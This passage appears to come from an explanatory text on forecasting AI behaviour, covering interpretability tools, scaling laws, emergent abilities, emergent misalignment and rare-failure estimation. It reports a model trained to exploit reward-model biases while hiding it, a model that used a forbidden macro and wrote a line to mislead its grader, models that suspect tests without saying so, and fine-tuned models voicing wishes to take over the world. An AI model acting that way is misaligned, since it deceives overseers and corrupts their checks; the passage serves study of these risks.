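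Two leading teams have nevertheless moved away from full explanation. Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small network adds modulo 113, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when those fail. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited a safety investigation at Anthropic in which adding a fixed pattern to a model's activity had worked better than more complicated tools.

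Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. This is partly because when a model attacks a real computer system or covers up something it was not allowed to do, investigators want to know what led to it and can't wait for a complete theory.

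These are decisions about how to spend researchers' time, and they don't show that full explanation is impossible. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, arguing that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening. It cites progress with models trained to have mostly zero weights, which leaves fewer connections to explain. Such models are somewhat less capable, and Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which the small, tidy circuits did not always match what the model computed.

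### Turning activity into text

The tool that Lindsey's team now finds most promising does not explain mechanisms at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder works as follows:

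1. The researchers run the model on a text and record its activity at one token in one layer, which is a list of thousands of numbers.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives this list in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
4. The software measures the distance between the two lists. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small distances.

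Nobody knows beforehand what the activity stands for, so nobody can mark a description as right or wrong. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the accuracy of the reconstruction serves as the standard instead. The researchers score it as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activity)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Initial training of both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

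A good score doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies could develop a private code in which, for example, "banana" means that the text is in French. In early experiments without the practice summaries, some verbalisers started to write garbled text while the score kept rising. In the later versions, rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so there is little sign of a code.

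A false statement can also help the reconstructor. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text doesn't name, but the title is still a strong hint that the text is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most, but deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting irrelevant ones. False claims about the text were common, and training did not make them rarer, so the researchers advise readers to trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

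These checks only work for claims about the text. There is no text to check a claim about the model's plans against, and the verbaliser may guess at things the activity doesn't contain. One way to test such a claim is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes to match. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line suggested that the model was going to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activity, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activity. When they added enough of it, "rabbit" disappeared and the next line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the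 resulting lines made little sense.

So the activity at the end of one line predicts a word the model hasn't reached yet. Running a copy for a few more tokens would reveal the word more reliably, but not why the model produces it. The reason matters more when something goes wrong. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote a word of it, as though the user were really a foreign speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found some. Knowing the cause, they could expect the same fault in other conversations where small clues suggest a foreign speaker.

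### Does looking inside beat watching from outside?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an audit for which they already knew the correct answer. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the study, all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, although they had not trained it to.

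This shows why finding a model's objective helps to predict its behaviour. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate could predict that the model would keep adding it. An auditor who discovered that the model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, and had read the list, could also predict the five behaviours that never appeared in its training.

Four teams of researchers then tried to find the hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. It's unclear how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data for the fake study, which doesn't require understanding the network.

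In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two by having an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the same model with different sets of tools. They counted an audit as successful if its report identified the model's knowledge of reward-model biases as the root cause. They trained the sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder on ordinary text without the fake documents, so that neither tool would merely be a way to search those documents.

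Agents that could talk to the model and read the text descriptions sometimes found the root cause without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and then found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. The descriptions also helped agents that could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in either case. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the objective that led the model to add it.

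The text descriptions added nothing, however, when agents could search only the first-stage training documents, which included the fake study. Those agents did well by searching for "reward model". The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause.

A real hidden objective would probably be harder to find, for two reasons. First, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had also learned about the fake study and could already describe the objective. A goal that a model acquired by accident might not match anything anyone has written. Second, the choice of layer mattered. The successful tool read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found signs of the objective. The output of tools that read a layer two-thirds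 of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the objective, and auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

For narrower predictions, the best method that uses a model's internal activity is often simple. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a layer's activity, which researchers train on labelled examples to detect something such as a harmful request. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported that such probes detected harmful intent better than methods based on sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Choosing neurons this way required no labelled examples, which is an advantage when nobody knows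 what to look for. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in models through extra training.

Access to a model's weights can improve predictions even if nobody can read the model's procedure, because it allows people to use probes. A probe detects whether a certain pattern is present, but it doesn't show how the pattern arose or what the model will do with it. A bank could use a probe to stop its chatbot when a customer appears to be planning a fraud, and it could measure how often the probe is right. But it couldn't use the probe to discover a behaviour it had never thought to label.

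### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Predicting models' behavior without examining their internals has worked as well as it has partly because models write out so much of their reasoning. If an agent's chain of thought includes a plan to delete a file, a monitor can stop the agent before it acts. This requires no knowledge of the weights and is often easier than predicting from internal activity, but it depends on the model needing to write the plan down.

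Newer models seem to have less need to write out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word *monitorability* for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

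An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows what a monitor might miss. During training, it had to complete a task without macros (small stored programs), but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written output did not explain why, but the text descriptions of its activity referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader. Researchers have also used such descriptions to find signs that a model suspected a test but did not say so.

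Other tools look for the unwritten steps more directly. The *Jacobian lens* estimates which words the activity in a middle layer is pushing the model towards, even if the model never writes them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools that turn activity into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. These tools also take a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so describing an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 500,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens, which an agent working for hours can easily exceed. Anyone monitoring such an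 agent has to choose which moments to look at, or pick them out with a probe that takes little computation.

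## Can the result of a training run be foreseen?

Probes, monitors and audits all need a finished model. A company about to train a new one would like to know earlier what the model will be able to do and how it will behave, preferably before paying for the computers. It can forecast one number, the loss, very well.

### Forecasting the loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. The loss at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

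Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because earlier words don't fully determine the next one. The second term is the extra loss from having only N weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the number of weights therefore shrinks the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling the number of tokens shrinks the third by about 18 percent. Researchers call such a formula a *scaling law*.

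An earlier scaling law, from 2020, had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on making models larger. The new formula implied that this was a mistake. Gopher, for example, was a large model trained on relatively little text, and a smaller model trained on more text should have done better with about the same amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Putting both models into the formula shows why:

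| | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 |

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast the loss of GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the amount of computation, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any early results from the run, and the forecast was very accurate.

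Like the gas law, this is a coarse-grained prediction. Nobody could have predicted any particular weight, but the average error followed a smooth curve. Such curves are easy to get wrong, though. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula becomes less accurate the further it is extended beyond the models used to fit it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, showed that the accuracy of the curve also depends on how carefully researchers choose the training settings, such as how far each step moves the weights. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each size of small model, but got an accurate one when they tried 256.

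### Sudden abilities

A developer can't tell from a low loss what a model can do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text. Very little of that text involves adding three-digit numbers, for example, so a model could become much better at addition with hardly any change in its loss.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion weights, with about five times as much computation as the GPT-3 version that made it.

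Experts misjudged some of these cases. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's design or its training. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance on the test without a major design change.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score a test can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

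| Chance of getting one token right | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number right out of ten | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 0.11 to 0.60. At an accuracy of 0.50 per token, a 100-question test would probably show no correct answers, and the model would seem to lack the ability altogether.

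Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic fitted the pattern. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, scores rose smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

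Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, but they doubted that this was the whole explanation. Later work supports their doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two exams by the probability a model assigned to the right answer, which can rise gradually. Scores still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

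People often want to know the all-or-nothing result. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails, even though the other digits are right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump and know what to look for. The reply of Schaeffer and colleagues still helps with forecasting when the smooth measure is known beforehand, because forecasters can extend its curve and use it to calculate the all-or-nothing score.

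OpenAI's researchers also recorded forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. They predicted how often it would solve programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On a different task, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the curve would have given a badly wrong forecast. OpenAI concedes in its report that some abilities "remain hard to predict".

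### The luck of the run

Some jumps are due to chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models that had to add numbers longer than those they had trained on. Models of the same size differed only in these random choices, but at many sizes they fell into two distinct groups, one that could do this and one that did badly. Someone who trains a single model of each size may therefore see a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on which group each model falls into.

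*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that chance played a similar role in language models with up to 410 million weights, using ten training runs for each size. A model gained an ability abruptly when it learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the task.

The chance of success rises with size, so the success rate can be predicted even when the result of a single run can't. This is less useful to a company that can afford only one large run. Repeating the run with the same seed would help predict the result only after the first run had finished.

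### How well forecasts of abilities have worked

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a model's score followed a simple curve as its loss fell on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend. The same task could also behave differently in two studies. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, perhaps because of details such as the number of answer choices.

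Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.10. A larger model might raise these to 0.30 and 0.35. It would then get the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a science test in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For about 90 percent of the questions, the probability of the right answer was closely related to the amount of computation used in training (a correlation above 0.75). When they compared the right answer with the wrong ones on offer, the correlation was that strong for only about 40 percent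 of the questions.

Researchers at Apple got better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted a curve directly to test scores:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

Here C is the computation used in training, and A and α differ from test to test. They fitted the curve to smaller models and used it to predict the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns to continue the curves, which reduced the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56 to 1.99 percent. One network can therefore help people forecast another's results without their understanding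 how either works.

These successes conflict with the 39 percent less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in much the same way and fitted the curve only to scores at least 5 points above chance. Their method can therefore forecast how fast an ability that models already show will improve, but not when a new one will appear. A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast. In practice, developers don't all train models alike. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models trained with similar amounts of computation differ widely in how well they reason or follow instructions.

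Lourie, Hu and Cho say that their result applies to current practice and that better methods may overcome it. One regularity looks promising. According to work cited in *Small-Scale Experiments*, models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This lets a developer compare designs cheaply, but it doesn't show what abilities models will have at a new, lower loss.

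Unlike the uncertainty that comes from undecidability or superior intelligence, this kind arises because the network's logic is learned. A programmer who adds a spelling checker to a handwritten program knows beforehand that it will check spelling, but someone who trains a larger language model knows only roughly what its loss will be and may find out later that it can also do something nobody planned. Aguirre thought this source of unpredictability was the most important for safety. However, it reflects the limits of present knowledge, and forecasts have been improving.

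### Narrow training, broad misconduct

A model's conduct can be harder to foresee than its abilities. Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, or train it a little further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to respond to simple programming tasks with insecure code. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, even in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write in *The Persona Selection Model* that it was surprising because nothing obvious connects writing insecure code with wanting to take over the world.

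Other researchers have since produced the effect in many models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it can result from training on wrong advice, on harmful text, through rewards, and even on harmless or unrelated data. It adds that how often a model misbehaves depends on the data, the model and the details of training, so no single figure describes the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 openly available models consistently became misaligned, and the effect tended to be more severe in larger models. The models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90 percent of the performance on the task.

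In the insecure-code experiment, a careful reader could at least see that something was wrong with the examples. *Subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, removes even that clue. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". Its output never mentions cats.
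3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The effect may be less general than it first seemed. The paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's models in the original experiments, but outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains it there because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

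Two studies from late 2026 give further evidence that it is hard to judge training data by reading it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. In November, Clarke and colleagues reported that adding clean data to harmful data can strengthen the harmful data's effect.

### Characters as an explanation

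Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, propose the *persona selection model* to explain many of these surprises. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to continue all kinds of text, including stories, speeches and arguments on web forums. To do this well, it has to represent many kinds of characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. On this view, the model is a bit like an author, and the assistant is like a character in the author's story.

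To predict the effect of a training example, one should therefore ask what sort of person would give the answer it contains. Someone who slips insecure code into a colleague's program is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a careless or malicious person in general. The same reasoning explains why training on old-fashioned names for birds led a model to produce the claim that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

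Researchers at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning had made the model misaligned. The misaligned behavior increased when they raised the feature's activity and decreased when they lowered it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, so the fine-tuning had apparently strengthened something the model had already learned from its earlier training text.

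The account also fits a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. If the training examples contain the same insecure code but the user explicitly asks for it, the model does not become broadly misaligned. A helpful assistant would write insecure code on request, so doing so is not a sign of bad character.

All these experiments came before Anthropic's essay, so it could only explain their results, not predict them, although the general idea is several years older, as the essay points out. It is also hard to say what would count against the account. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one model answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct, which few human characters would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent assistant and failing. They may be right, but if every strange output can be explained as a failed portrayal, the account rules out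 very little. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it covers.

A study that they cite in favour of the persona account shows how the account can leave a forecast open. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that behaved better after their early training included extra text about AI systems that behave well. This text didn't protect them against emergent misalignment, however. All four of the study's main models, whatever their early training, became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. The persona account can accommodate either this result or the opposite one, since it doesn't specify how much bad advice it takes to outweigh a given amount of text about good behaviour.

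### Forecasts made before training

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025, which made the idea measurable. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, software can compute a persona vector from just a description of a trait, such as flattery. It collects the model's internal activity when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first to get the vector. Adding the flattery vector to the model's activity makes the model more flattering, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

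The vector can also help to forecast the effect of training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's flattering answers score an average of 3 along the vector and its frank ones score 1. If the answers in a new training set score 2.5 and the model's own answers to the same questions score 1.2, training on the new set will probably make the model more flattering. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity on a test question *before* fine-tuning could help to predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards.

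In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far of whether people can foresee such changes. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misconduct, such as flattery and deception, before and after. This gave them over 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this data clearly increase this misconduct?"

Each forecaster was scored on pairs of cases, one in which the misconduct increased and one in which it didn't. The score is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave a higher probability of an increase to the case where it happened. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Leading language models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a test with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was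 right 51 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be.

Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that combines four numbers:

- how often this kind of misconduct increased in other training runs
- how consistently the data push the model towards it
- how strongly the data push towards *any* of the 16 kinds
- how often the model already misbehaved in this way

A language model estimates the second and third numbers from the data, and a simple formula with fitted weights turns all four into a probability. This forecaster scored 0.80 and was correct about 70 percent of the time on data sets and stronger models not used in the fitting.

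The formula relies almost entirely on the third number, which Chen and colleagues included because of the persona explanation. If training shifts the model's whole character, data that strongly encourage one kind of misconduct should increase other kinds too. As expected, the third number had a correlation of 0.79 with how many kinds of misconduct increased after training. An explanation that researchers found after the first surprises has thus helped to predict new cases. But the same result would be expected under any theory in which misconduct spreads from one area to others, so it doesn't single out the persona explanation.

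The test was also easier than the one a company would face. Each data set had about 1,000 examples, and the researchers had written many of them to produce a particular kind of misconduct. They measured the results with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the models usually did better on those questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open conversation. For a data set this small, a developer can fine-tune a copy of the model and test it, which is slower but more reliable than a forecast that is wrong three times in ten. A forecast would be more useful before a training run that costs millions, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

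The forecaster also requires someone to name the kinds of misconduct in advance, and the 16 kinds it uses come from earlier research. Before 2025, someone listing the possible effects of training a model on insecure code would probably not have included output expressing a wish to take over the world.

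## Can tests of a finished model predict its behaviour in use?

Developers can test a finished model directly instead of forecasting what training will produce. They can give it thousands of tasks and count its failures. The count lets them estimate how often the model will fail on similar inputs, but it is much less useful for predicting very rare failures or behaviour on new kinds of input.

### What a clean record shows

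Suppose a model fails at each use with the same small probability p, independently of its other uses. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would produce no failures.

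If a bank's chatbot answers 10,000 test questions without a fault, this gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent on its fault rate, which still allows 300,000 faults in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. The bank would need three billion faultless test answers to lower the limit to one in a billion.

Real tests often break the rule's assumptions. If the bank made its 10,000 questions by rewording 100 questions 100 times each, it may have learned little more than it would from 100 tests, for which the rule gives a limit of 3 percent. If the program that marks the answers misses half of the faults, the limit doubles. If next year's customers ask about a product that didn't exist during the test, the rule doesn't apply to their questions.

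The derivation doesn't depend on weights or training, so the rule works equally well for light bulbs and handwritten payroll programs. Programmers can usually also explain why their code works, but the owner of a trained network may have only the test results.

### Which tasks a model can do

We can't tell from an average score which tasks a model will get right. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but a forecast based on that score alone would give it the same chance on the easiest problem as on the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success question by question.

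The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains, since ten easy additions are harder to get right than one. Each scale starts at 0 and has no upper limit, but the researchers grouped levels 5 and above together. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was out may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

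A language model used the scales to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers gave the same questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

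To make more exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model. The program takes a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. As in the test of misconduct forecasts, they scored it on pairs of questions, here one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The score is the share of pairs in which the program gave the higher probability to the question the model got right, so guessing would score 0.5.

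| Questions to predict | Score on pairs | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From tasks left out of the program's training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From whole test collections left out | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time. An error of 0.04 means the stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average. So even on unfamiliar collections, the program could predict fairly accurately how many questions a model would get right, though it was less good at predicting which ones.

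A language model fine-tuned to make the same forecasts did as well as the small program on familiar tasks but worse on new ones (0.79). Training it took 300 hours per model on a specialised chip, whereas the small program needed four seconds on an ordinary one. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a large test.

The forecasts lost the most accuracy on models that reason at length. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make those models fail. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, got 84 percent right, and today's models would get more, so forecasting their failures requires harder questions. The study also includes few tasks that require a model to act over many steps. Its forecasts cover only whether a model can do something, such as write a convincing false tip to the police, and not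 whether it will.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close it came to failing. Because a language model draws its words at random, the same query may lead to a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer the next time. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A single forward pass is enough to calculate this probability for a particular harmful sentence, even if the model has never produced that sentence.

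Much of the risk comes from the worst queries, and the worst of a million is likely to be worse than the worst of a thousand. *Extreme value theory*, which engineers also use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes how such maximums grow. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the share of queries that score above s then follows a simple rule when s is high:

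ln(share) = a × s + b

They find a and b by drawing the best straight line through the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the level that only one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries. In terms of the original probability, it is

−ln(p) = C / n^k

where C and k depend only on a and b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01 percent and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1 percent. Then −ln(p) has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter, and the formula implies that it will fall by a quarter with every further factor of ten.

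| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(p) for the worst query | 9.21 | 6.91 | 5.18 | 3.89 | 2.91 |
| Elicitation probability | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.56% | 2.1% | 5.4% |

The researchers tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they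 may persuade a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

An estimate of when a model will first fail can be useful even if it is off by a factor of 50, an error that would make a weather forecast useless. When a test has produced no failures, such an estimate can still distinguish between a first failure after ten thousand queries and one after a billion.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas a billion uses is 100,000 times as many as 10,000 tests. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but a determined attacker will invent new kinds of query.

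Small risks also accumulate over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 percent, although no single query looks risky. Measuring risks this small by repeating the same query takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate each query's risk with less computation, and uses the results to forecast how risky the worst future queries will be.

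### Using the weights to find rare outputs

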